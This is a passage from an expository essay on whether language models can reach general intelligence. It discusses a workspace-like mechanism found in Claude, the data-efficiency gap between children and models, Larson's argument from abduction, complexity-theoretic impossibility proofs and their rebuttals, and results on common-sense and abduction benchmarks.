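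W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final state into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts rather than what it is about to say. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

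The method searches for activity that the model can report, so its reportability is expected. But the researchers found that the same activity also had four other properties of a workspace. The model could bring a concept into it on instruction, reason with what it held and use the contents for different tasks, and most of the model's processing stayed outside it. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new activity undid most of the improvement. This is much better evidence about how the model works than a brain score, because the researchers intervened and saw the effects.

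The finding is still some way from showing that the model works like a brain. Gurnee's group point out that a transformer has no obviously separate processors competing for entry. Information also passes through its layers once per token, whereas in the brain it circulates. The group take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and *J-Space*, an outside account that reproduces a small example on an open model, agrees that the finding doesn't settle this. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, wrote a detailed commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). But Gurnee's paper had changed partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is not a fully independent check.

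If the finding holds up, it supports workspace theory. A shared store lets one part of a system write a result once and many others read it, which would be useful in computers as well as brains. The finding would also weaken the case for copying the brain, because training produced the shared store without anyone designing it. But the models may simply have picked up the arrangement from their training text, in which people describe their own thoughts.

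### A hundred million words and thirty-three trillion tokens

Brains and language models differ most obviously in how much language they need. According to Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, a child receives between 10 million and 100 million words in early development. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 100 million by the age of 13, against 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. It calls this a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give about five. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, some 330,000 times the 13-year-old's total. (The difference between tokens and words hardly matters at this scale.)

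Feng's group also trained small models on transcripts of what children hear, recorded by cameras worn by children from 20 families. Trained on one family's data, a small version of GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence out of two about 55% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. With all 20 families' data it reached 67%, but it stayed at 50% on questions of basic world knowledge. The transcripts came to only 2.8 million tokens, far less than a child hears while growing up, so the results can't be fairly compared with children's learning. They do suggest that grammar is easier to learn from a little speech than facts about the world are.

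The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, thinks the gap reveals a different kind of learning. He considers three ways to explain it away.

Patel disputes the idea that evolution trained the brain, arguing that the genome is too small to hold the result of such training. Three billion base pairs at two bits each make about 750 megabytes, while DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. Evolution could have supplied good settings and goals for learning, but not most of what people learn.

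**Children also see, hear and touch.** The LessWrong essay estimates that these senses supply at least as much data as a leading model's training text. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at least a hundred times less. The estimates differ because there is no agreed way to measure how much data an eye takes in. But people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that the amount of sensory data isn't the explanation.

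**The brain is bigger.** The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and larger networks need less data. But under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, even an infinitely large model would need far more text than a person to match Chinchilla. Chinchilla's limited size added 0.0815 to its prediction error, and its limited text added 0.0752. An infinitely large model would have no error from size, so it could have 0.1567 from limited text and still match Chinchilla. That would cut the text it needs by a factor of (0.1567 ÷ 0.0752)^(1/0.3658), or about 7, to some 190 billion tokens. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million by adulthood, so the gap would still be nearly a thousandfold. The formula describes one family of networks and may fail this far outside the range it was fitted to, but it doesn't support the idea that size alone closes the gap.

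The LessWrong author believes that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and engineering choices. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent about 17 years learning about objects, roads and other people. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and his colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by disguising the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple video game. The time people took to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than 20. A trained language model has background knowledge too, and can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example. Some game-playing programs also need little experience, because they learn a model of the game and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2 beat the human average on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, though it did badly at games that need long exploration.

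Patel answers the point about background knowledge by noting that educated people don't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while laboratories still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a trained model to acquire. A model learns quickly but temporarily from an example in its context, and it still needs a great deal of data to acquire a lasting skill. This comparison is more telling than the one between a child and an untrained network, and it suggests that present methods lack something. As Patel says, this may not matter for many purposes, since a company can train a model once, however inefficiently, and use it billions of times.

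### Byrnes's case for a more brain-like design

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, goes further than Patel and expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. By his standard, a general AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and take it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can. He thinks this algorithm is mainly in the cortex, which he sees as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for.

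This resembles Hawkins's argument, but Byrnes doesn't think anyone has found the algorithm. He says that dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict each other, and that anyone with a correct and complete theory could build a simulation that does what the cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. That gave them impressive abilities quickly, but he expects it to limit them to roughly what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language to copy created one with its own grammar, but he says a language model never trained on grammatical language would not start producing it. His *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* addresses the objection that reinforcement learning might remove this limit. One reader summarises the argument as saying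 that imitation teaches a model something with every token, while reinforcement learning needs vastly more tokens to teach as much. An attempt thousands of tokens long may produce only a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information.

Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, and that training it will take a thousand times less computation than GPT-4 did. He hopes nobody builds it soon, because he expects it to be extremely dangerous. His guess about computation rests on his views of what the brain computes, and he says his essay doesn't argue for his belief that language models will never match this new kind of AI.

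Defenders of the continuity view have two replies. First, language models might be enough to reach general ability. They have begun to contribute new mathematical results, so they are not strictly limited to existing human knowledge, and the length of task they can complete keeps growing. Second, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing chess the way people do, and the brain proves only that a better learner is possible, not that engineers have to build one to get general ability.

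Language models might also discover the better design themselves. Byrnes expects them to remain useful tools for researchers, as search engines are. He adds that it would matter little to him if they did find it, because he is worried about the world that follows. It would matter a great deal to the continuity view, because present methods would then have led to the new design, even if that design was very different. So far, OpenAI's research agents are useful assistants but have not discovered new paradigms. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that an early, weak version of the new method might instead work alongside language models and gradually take over more of the work, in which case neither side would be clearly right.

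### Results that would decide it

If an AI built around a language model passed Byrnes's company test by founding and running such a business alone, his claim about language models would be false. Continued failure would prove less, because supporters of language models could always ask for a larger one.

Researchers could test sooner whether the workspace is a case of real convergence. They could look for a workspace in a network that had never seen human writing, such as one trained only on games or on video without speech. If they found one, the network could not have learned it from people's descriptions of their thoughts.

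The best test for the missing principle is to give a learner only about as much experience as a human gets. The BabyLM challenge, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), already limits entrants to 100 million or 10 million words, but it tests language rather than general ability. In his reply to the LessWrong essay, Byrnes proposes a harder test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving practice, and has to drive like a person. He says no existing algorithm could. The essay's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person, but allows it about two years of driving experience, which is hundreds of times more than 30 hours. The author also accepts that a few ideas are still missing.

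The design of the first program to pass would matter as much as the fact that it passed. If a much larger transformer passed after training on video, that would show that the gap came from scale and data. If the program used a learning rule or circuit that neuroscientists first worked out in the cortex, and failed when its designers removed that part, brain-inspired theories would have the evidence they have lacked since Rosenblatt.

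## Whether abduction is beyond systems that learn from data

Larson argues that general intelligence needs abduction, that learning from data is induction, and that induction will not produce abduction, even combined with deduction. If he is right, neither a transformer trained on video nor a program built around a learning rule from the cortex could become generally intelligent, because both learn from data, and more training would not help. Because this is an argument from logic, it could fail even if today's systems are as limited as he thinks.

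### Choosing an explanation and thinking of one

Peirce used the word "abduction" both for forming an explanatory hypothesis and for choosing one, as Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of research on abduction in language models. Most scholars think he mainly meant forming one. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced "inference to the best explanation", which concerned choosing a hypothesis. Peter Lipton later combined the two in a process of generating a few plausible candidates and then accepting the best.

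Computers are good at choosing. In the wet-street example from TechTalks, the sun is out and the pavement is dry, and a Bayesian network that knows only about rain and burst hydrants has to blame a hydrant. Suppose somebody gives the program a better list. Each explanation comes with a prior probability, and with the probability of this scene (a wet street, a dry pavement and sun) if the explanation is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers and divides by the total. With illustrative figures, it gives:

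| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the scene | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 2.7% |
| Street-washing tanker | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 88.5% |
| Burst pipe | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0010 | 8.8% |

Rain starts out fifteen times as likely as the tanker, but it would almost always have wetted the pavement too. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the best explanation takes more than weighing probabilities like these. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, report that some, including Lipton, regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' rule. Igor Douven would give the best explanation a higher probability than the rule does, which would put the tanker above 88%.

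On either view, somebody had to write the three rows of the table. If you now notice cameras and lights on stands beside the road, and cameras are equally unlikely under all three explanations, say one chance in 10,000, the probability of the tanker stays at 88%. But you might guess that a film crew has hosed down the road because wet tarmac looks good on screen. If the film crew has a prior of one in 10,000, a 50% chance of producing the scene and a 90% chance of bringing cameras, its probability comes out at about 98%. The arithmetic was correct both times, but the first list left out the right answer. Nobody could fill in a row for "something else" either, without some idea of how likely it is to wet a street but not the pavement.

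Larson is therefore right that Bayes' rule doesn't come up with hypotheses. But his description of abduction makes the gap look less absolute. He writes that people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities" which hypotheses seem plausible. That also describes choosing from a list too long to write down. If the possibilities exist in some sense before anybody thinks of them, then thinking of one means searching for it, which computers can do.

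### Formal accounts of abduction

Computer scientists have defined abduction precisely enough to program it. John and Susan Josephson, in their 1994 book *Abductive Inference*, gave it this pattern: there are some data, a hypothesis would explain them if it were true, no other hypothesis explains them as well, and so the hypothesis is probably true. Tom Bylander and his colleagues, including John Josephson, had turned this into mathematics in 1991. In their definition, an abduction problem has four parts:

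- D, the data that need explaining
- H, a finite set of individual hypotheses
- a function that gives the data explained by any combination of hypotheses
- a function that ranks the combinations by plausibility.

An explanation is a combination of hypotheses that accounts for all the data and would not do so if any hypothesis were removed. An explanation is best if no other is more plausible. Suppose the data are a wet street, a smell of soap and a traffic jam. A tanker would explain the wet street and the smell, a burst pipe would explain the wet street and the jam, and roadworks would explain only the jam. The tanker and the roadworks together are an explanation, and so are the tanker and the pipe. All three are not, because either the pipe or the roadworks could be removed and the other two would still account for all the data.

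Thirty hypotheses allow more than a billion combinations, so it matters how long a search takes. Bylander's group found that if the hypotheses don't interfere with each other, a program can quickly find an explanation by starting with all of them and discarding any it doesn't need. The problem becomes NP-hard if some hypotheses rule others out, if one can cancel another's effects, or if the program must find the most plausible combination. No known method for NP-hard problems avoids an explosion in running time in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This doesn't give people an advantage over machines, because a doctor considering thirty possible diseases doesn't check a billion combinations either, and a program can also use shortcuts.

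Larson's objection that such accounts offer abduction in name only applies to this definition, because H is given as part of the problem. Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Computational Systems*, largely support him. They use the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's terms, calling the task of coming up with hypotheses the "fill-up problem" and the task of choosing among them the "cut-down problem". They find that abductive logic programming works well for diagnosis in closed, well-defined domains but struggles with open-ended problems. A widely discussed schema by the logicians Dov Gabbay and John Woods captures the form of Peirce's inference, but it doesn't explain where hypotheses come from or what makes one worth investigating. Woods has written that the foundations of a full account are still incomplete.

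But a program can generate the members of H from stored parts and rules for combining them, so nobody has to write them out one by one. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, it can form 100 million sentences in which one thing does something to another, including "a film crew hosed the road", even if nobody entered that sentence. The fill-up problem then becomes finding a good candidate among many bad ones, which is still hard.

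People may not reach a new hypothesis in one leap. Sood and colleagues describe how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the cycle by which the liver makes urea. He noticed that ornithine greatly increased urea production, and supposed that it played a central part in some cycle, without a clear idea of the mechanism. This rough guess was enough for him to decide what to try next. He found that chemically similar substances had no such effect, which suggested that something specific about ornithine's structure was essential. Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon later wrote a program, KEKADA, that retraced much of this path using rules of thumb for following up surprises. The program shows that part of what looks like inspiration can be broken into steps, but it doesn't show that a machine could have made the discovery, because Kulkarni and Simon knew what Krebs had discovered when they wrote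 the rules.

### A list that contains every explanation

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, took the idea of an unwritten list to its limit. In 1964 he proposed a method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s, x. Leaving out some technicalities, the weight of x is:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x

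The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x). Length is measured in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. Suppose x is 01 repeated twenty times. The short program "print 01 forever" and the longer program "print 01 twenty times, then only 1s" both fit x, as do countless others. The short one has much more weight, so the method predicts that the pattern will very probably continue.

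Solomonoff's method never has to invent a hypothesis because it starts with every explanation that a computer could simulate, including the tanker and the film crew. New data only remove the programs that got them wrong. The method also learns efficiently. If a computable process generates the data, the sum of the method's expected squared prediction errors over an endless sequence is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 347.

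A machine that could do this would refute Larson's claim that deduction and induction together can't substitute for abduction. Running a program is as mechanical as a deduction, and adjusting weights to fit the data is induction. The successful hypotheses come from the list of programs, so they wouldn't have to be "in the data", which Larson told TechTalks is where a learning system's inferences must be.

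No machine can compute M(x), though, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print x. Some run forever without printing anything more, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can run more and more programs and add their weights as they succeed, but it can never determine how close its total is to the true one. Even without this problem, the search would take too long. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years. The preference for short programs is also an assumption, and Woods, for one, sees no reason why simpler explanations should be more likely to be true.

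Solomonoff induction therefore shows that logic doesn't rule out forming hypotheses by induction, but it is little help in building a machine. A person who sees the wet street thinks of a tanker within seconds, after trying hardly any alternatives. Larson can fairly say that he wants this ability explained, and that a method that tries every hypothesis doesn't explain it.

### The training procedure and the trained program

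Larson's claim that no two kinds of inference combine to make the third is true of the forms of arguments, but it would rule out too much if applied to machines. Every program runs as a series of mechanical steps, each fixed by the ones before. If nothing made of such steps could perform abduction, then no program could, even one written by somebody who had the theory of abduction that Larson is calling for. Larson doesn't believe that, since he told TechTalks that search won't lead to abduction "without a revolution in thinking about inference", which implies that it might after one.

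Critics can make a similar objection about learning. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit examples, which can fairly be called induction, but the resulting program need not work by induction itself. Natural selection, for example, kept whatever had worked in past environments without forming hypotheses, yet it produced brains that form them. Larson himself says that nature produced general intelligence. A process without abduction can therefore produce a system that has it. Selection had hundreds of millions of years, however, so this doesn't show that training will succeed with the resources anyone could provide.

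In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues examined a much smaller case, a transformer trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. It was trained on the answers for about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those answers and got the rest wrong, but after much more training it got nearly all of the rest right. The researchers found that it had learned to represent each number as a rotation and to add two numbers by combining their rotations, using identities from trigonometry, although the training examples contained nothing about rotations. Inductive training had therefore produced a program that calculates its answers.

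Larson could reply that the answers were already in the data, since the examples are enough to determine the rule. But in that sense the shape of Mars's orbit was already in Tycho Brahe's observations, from which Johannes Kepler worked out that it is an ellipse. Either "in the data" covers Kepler's discovery, and being confined to the data is not much of a limitation, or it doesn't, and the little network also found something that was not in its data. A better reply is that clock arithmetic is deduction, and that a network that learned to calculate might still be unable to learn to guess.

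The design of neural networks doesn't seem to rule out abduction. Mathematicians have proved that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as you like. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, takes this to mean that networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question is whether they can learn them from a feasible amount of data. He finds that many arguments against language models that sound like claims about what is possible in principle are actually claims about learning. Larson's argument is much more plausible as a claim about learning, but it then needs evidence about what networks learn in training, which the distinction between kinds of inference can't provide.

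Some critics reject the appeal to these theorems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that general AI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can make will capture. They stress that intelligence has to operate in "non-ergodic" environments, roughly those where even a very long record of the past need not reveal the odds of what comes next. This is a more technical version of Larson's complaint that induction can't handle novelty, although he grants that general AI may be possible. Their argument would be a good reason to doubt that anyone can build an exact model of a person. But a general AI would only have to cope with such environments about as well as people do, and people have no exact model of them and often get things wrong.

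### Learning from new attempts

Reinforcement learning fits Larson's description of machine learning even less well, because the system generates its own attempts. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, started with only the rules of Go and learned only by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Its best moves can't have come from human games, because it was never given any. A language model's solutions to graded mathematics problems need not come from its training text either.

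Larson's defenders call this induction because the system generalises from past attempts. By that standard Krebs was also doing induction, since he learned from past experiments, so the label doesn't distinguish what machines do from what people do.

A better reply for Larson's supporters is that the rules of Go determine who wins, but no such rule scores explanations of a wet street, so somebody has to go and look for the tanker. Experiments can also supply scores, but they are slower and more expensive than games, and for a historical question there may be no experiment to run.

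Scoring is also limited because it can only reinforce attempts that the system makes. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right idea on each attempt, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including it. If the chance is one in a billion, that falls to about 0.1%, and training will usually have nothing to reward. The method therefore needs a fairly good source of ideas to begin with. Partial successes help, just as a rough guess helped Krebs, but only if the scorer can recognise them.

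Language models might provide such a source. Floridi and colleagues accept that these models produce plausible hypotheses, but deny that they do so by abduction. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may list a weak battery and thick engine oil, then name the battery as the likelier cause. According to Floridi's group, the model is repeating a pattern from the many explanations of car trouble that people have written. A person infers from smoke that there is a real fire, whereas the model predicts that the word "fire" will follow. Floridi's group also says that models tend to offer explanations even when the evidence doesn't justify one, which they call "over-abduction".

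Floridi's group say that language models seem to manage the discovery half of reasoning, which supplies candidate explanations, but not the justification half, which checks them against reality. Larson thinks discovery is the part nobody knows how to program. If Floridi's group are right about what models can do, models lack the half that experiments and Bayes' rule already help with. They would answer that the discovery is only apparent, because the ideas come from people. That may well be true in the car battery example. But they infer it largely from the way models learn, by picking up statistical patterns in text, and the clock-arithmetic network shows that this kind of training can produce more than a stock of remembered patterns. Whether a model can produce an explanation that nobody had written down would be much better evidence, for either side, than how it was trained.

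### A proof that learning would take too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that finding a human-like program by learning from examples is intractable, meaning that the time and data required quickly become unmanageable as situations grow more complex. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and they don't argue that any kind of inference is missing.

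They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. Her task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies:

probability that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here n measures the complexity of the situations. Chance is the share of possible behaviours that a person might display, so 10 out of 1,000 would make it 1%. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. She also doesn't have to succeed every time.

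The proof compares her task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples that each consist of a string of n bits and a label, 0 or 1. You also know that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result that makes this intractable, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The argument then goes as follows:

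1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for her task.
2. Take any case of the puzzle and give its examples to her method, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
3. Test the program she gets on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
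5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so she has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They write that such systems can only be "decoys", however impressive they seem.

### What the proof assumes about people

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, so her method might fail on them and still learn human behaviour. To rule this out, the proof's appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution" of the examples. This is far harder than learning human behaviour, and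 computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are practically impossible to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and shows that every step still holds. Yet neural networks have classified those photographs well since 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. These tasks are learnable because their examples have a structure that the proof ignores. Similarly, in logic, it is hard in general to tell whether a set of conditions can all be true together, but a computer can do it quickly if each condition involves only two statements.

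Human behaviour has plenty of structure. People's chess moves obey the rules, and most of what people say follows a grammar. Engineers can also design networks around assumptions that suit the data, as they do with convolutional networks for images. No learning method is better than any other on average over all conceivable problems, but nobody needs a method that works for all of them. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" mathematically, then show that no built-in assumptions could make that behaviour learnable.

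Supporters of the proof might argue that human behaviour does include the hard cases. A person with enough time and a pencil can follow any procedure, including one that encrypts messages, and a good cipher is impractical to learn from its inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy answers that the procedure might be easy to learn if the record includes the person's working, and that if the record leaves out a secret key, the task is impossible for uninteresting reasons. A machine also wouldn't have to crack ciphers to be human-like, since people can't crack them from inputs and outputs alone either.

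Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but he doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved general AI inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable needs a practical procedure that is guaranteed to find it, and that nobody has one. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on their theorem.

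In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also addresses claims that no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time, pointing out that the Earth did produce it. If the task is intractable, either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second option isn't absurd, because only a planet where it happened would have anyone to notice. The argument doesn't apply directly to Dr. Ingenia, since evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, but it makes any proof that human abilities are out of reach harder to believe.

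### What is left of Larson's premises

General intelligence does need abduction if abduction means thinking of good explanations and choosing well among them. A system that couldn't do this would fail at science, medicine and most conversation. But this defines abduction by what a system can do, so any mechanism that does it counts. If Larson means a particular human process, he still has to show that no other process would work. Other processes often do work, as when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through far more positions than a person could.

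Larson's division of AI into deduction and induction is less convincing. It fits Cyc and the text-prediction stage of a language model quite well, but it describes how engineers build or train a system, which doesn't settle how the finished system reasons. His claim that two kinds of inference can't be combined into a third is true of argument forms, but it doesn't limit what a program can do. He needs both the division and this claim to conclude that present methods will fail because today's systems do little abduction, so his conclusion doesn't follow.

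It is still largely true that nobody has a theory of abduction. Bylander's definition covers only choosing among explanations already supplied, and Solomonoff's covers everything but can't be computed. But the lack of a theory proves less than it used to. A programmer who wants to write abduction by hand needs a theory of it, which is a large part of why Cyc disappointed. Nobody had a theory of face recognition good enough to program either, yet networks learned to recognise faces from examples. The lack of a theory therefore doesn't prove that training will fail, though it does mean that nobody can promise it will succeed. To find out, researchers have to give trained systems puzzling facts whose explanations appear neither in the question nor in the training text.

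## What tests of common sense and hypothesis-making show

Few published tests are that strict, and the one that Larson's supporters cited when his book came out is much simpler. A program reads a sentence and has to identify what a pronoun refers to. Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021), a report of a talk Larson gave that November, gives the example of a speaker telling an audience that computers do impressive things but "they" will never achieve artificial intelligence. Readers take "they" to mean the computers. If the speaker warns instead that "they" will be sorry if they bought one of this year's models, "they" means the audience. According to the report, computers get stuck on such sentences because they can't infer the answer from the context.

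### Winograd schemas

Researchers call a proper pair of this kind a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In the example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes who "they" refers to. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so a reader has to know why a council might refuse a permit.

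Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2010 to use such sentences in place of the Turing test. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), the two versions may differ by only a word or two, and no shortcut should give the answer away. Levesque ruled out a pair about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. The example in the Mind Matters report breaks both rules. Its endings differ by far more than a word or two, and the verb "bought" gives the answer away because computers don't buy things.

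The pairing makes a good schema hard to solve with a simple shortcut. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one version and too small in the other. A program that always picks the nearer noun gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%.

At a public contest in 2016, no program did much better than guessing. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. Guessing on that many sentences would nearly always score within six points of 50%, so this result was not luck. In November 2019 a team led by Keisuke Sakaguchi at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90.1%.

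Sakaguchi's team had set out to show how much machines still lacked. It collected about 44,000 new sentences of the same type and filtered out those a program could solve by word association. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* presented the work as evidence that machines don't really understand what they read. But the team got its 90.1% on the old sentences by training a network on the new ones.

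In *Review of Erik Larson's THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, Dembski (2021) wrote in April that machines "do no better than chance" on Winograd schemas, in a passage that Mind Matters reprinted. This had been false for almost two years. Dembski was summarising Larson's book, so the mistake may be his or Larson's.

### Why the designers doubted the result

Levesque had designed the challenge with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who are among Kocijan's co-authors. They believe machines beat the test without acquiring common sense. Several people had warned them. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever engineers, who would find brute-force tricks for this one narrow problem. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it, as Kocijan, then a graduate student,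 later did.

Kocijan and colleagues give several reasons for their doubts. Someone who knows that large things don't fit into small containers can use that knowledge to load a van or follow a film in which somebody packs, whereas a network may have learned only enough about word patterns to work out what the pronoun refers to. The schemas also covered common sense very unevenly, and only one required reasoning about what people think other people believe. Davis could write only about three an hour, because English restricts pronouns in ways that spoil most attempts. The designers also didn't require a program to explain its answers, because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

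They mainly regret assuming that machines would have to solve the problem as people do. This criticism of the test is fair, but it also undermines how Larson's side used it. If a program can pass without common sense, failing shows only that it is bad at working out what pronouns refer to, not that it lacks common sense. Dembski can't count the failures as evidence against machines unless he also counts the successes in their favour.

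Kocijan's group, writing when ChatGPT was new, suggested replacing short questions with larger tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day, with some mistakes, so these tasks have become harder to use as evidence against them.

### Choosing the likelier explanation

Winograd schemas test abduction only indirectly. In 2020 Chandra Bhagavatula and his colleagues published a more direct test called ART. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and two sentences that might link them. Suppose Ana leaves a cake on the kitchen table and comes home to an empty plate and a sick dog. "The dog climbed onto a chair" explains this better than "Ana had used her grandmother's recipe". The best model at the time chose the right sentence on 68.9% of questions, compared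 with 91.4% for people.

Salimi and colleagues ran newer models on ART and similar tests for their April 2026 survey. The strongest model they used was GPT-5.4. These are the results for tests in which the model only had to choose:

| Test | Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Choose the sentence that links two events | 87.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE | Choose the likelier of two causes | 87.4% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
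| True Detective | Solve a long mystery from a list of answers | 39.7% | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR | Name the murderer in a short mystery | 68.0% | 60.8% | 92.1% |

Models have closed about four fifths of the gap on ART since 2020. GPT-5.4 comes close to the average person's score on True Detective, though the best human solvers exceed 80%. On MuSR, however, it scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between each story's two suspects.

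The MuSR scores are probably low largely because of the instructions. Salimi's group told the models to give only the number of the answer, whereas a person can go back over the clues. When Zayne Sprague and his colleagues introduced MuSR, the original GPT-4 scored about 80% on the murder stories after writing out its reasoning. A newer model is unlikely to be worse at these stories than GPT-4. The survey measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which is a poor guide to their limits now that so much of their training goes into working through problems at length.

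### Writing an explanation from scratch

Larson cares more about where hypotheses come from, and one result in the survey seems to support him. In a test called DDXPlus, the model reads a description of a patient. When Salimi's group gave GPT-5.4 a list of possible diseases, it ranked the right one among its top three in 98.7% of cases. When it had to name three diseases without a list, it included the right one in only 63.0%.

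Part of that drop comes from the marking. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the answers with the recorded diagnosis and was instructed to reject any disease broader or narrower than the right one. A doctor who wrote "pneumonia" for a particular type of pneumonia would also have failed. Even so, a gap of 36 points is large, and the smallest model in the survey showed a similar one, falling from 70.0% to 32.0%. The gap is good evidence that coming up with a hypothesis is harder for these models than recognising one. The survey gives no figures for doctors on either version, and they would presumably find a list helpful too.

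Results differ on a test called UNcommonsense, in which the model has to explain an unlikely outcome of an ordinary situation. In one example, a man dances so badly at a club that he breaks a friend's toe, yet his friends keep inviting him. One possible explanation is that they found his dancing hilarious. The judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to ones written by paid volunteers 84% of the time, and GPT-4o's 56% of the time. When the survey used improved versions of the human answers, GPT-5.4 still won 61.5% of the comparisons.

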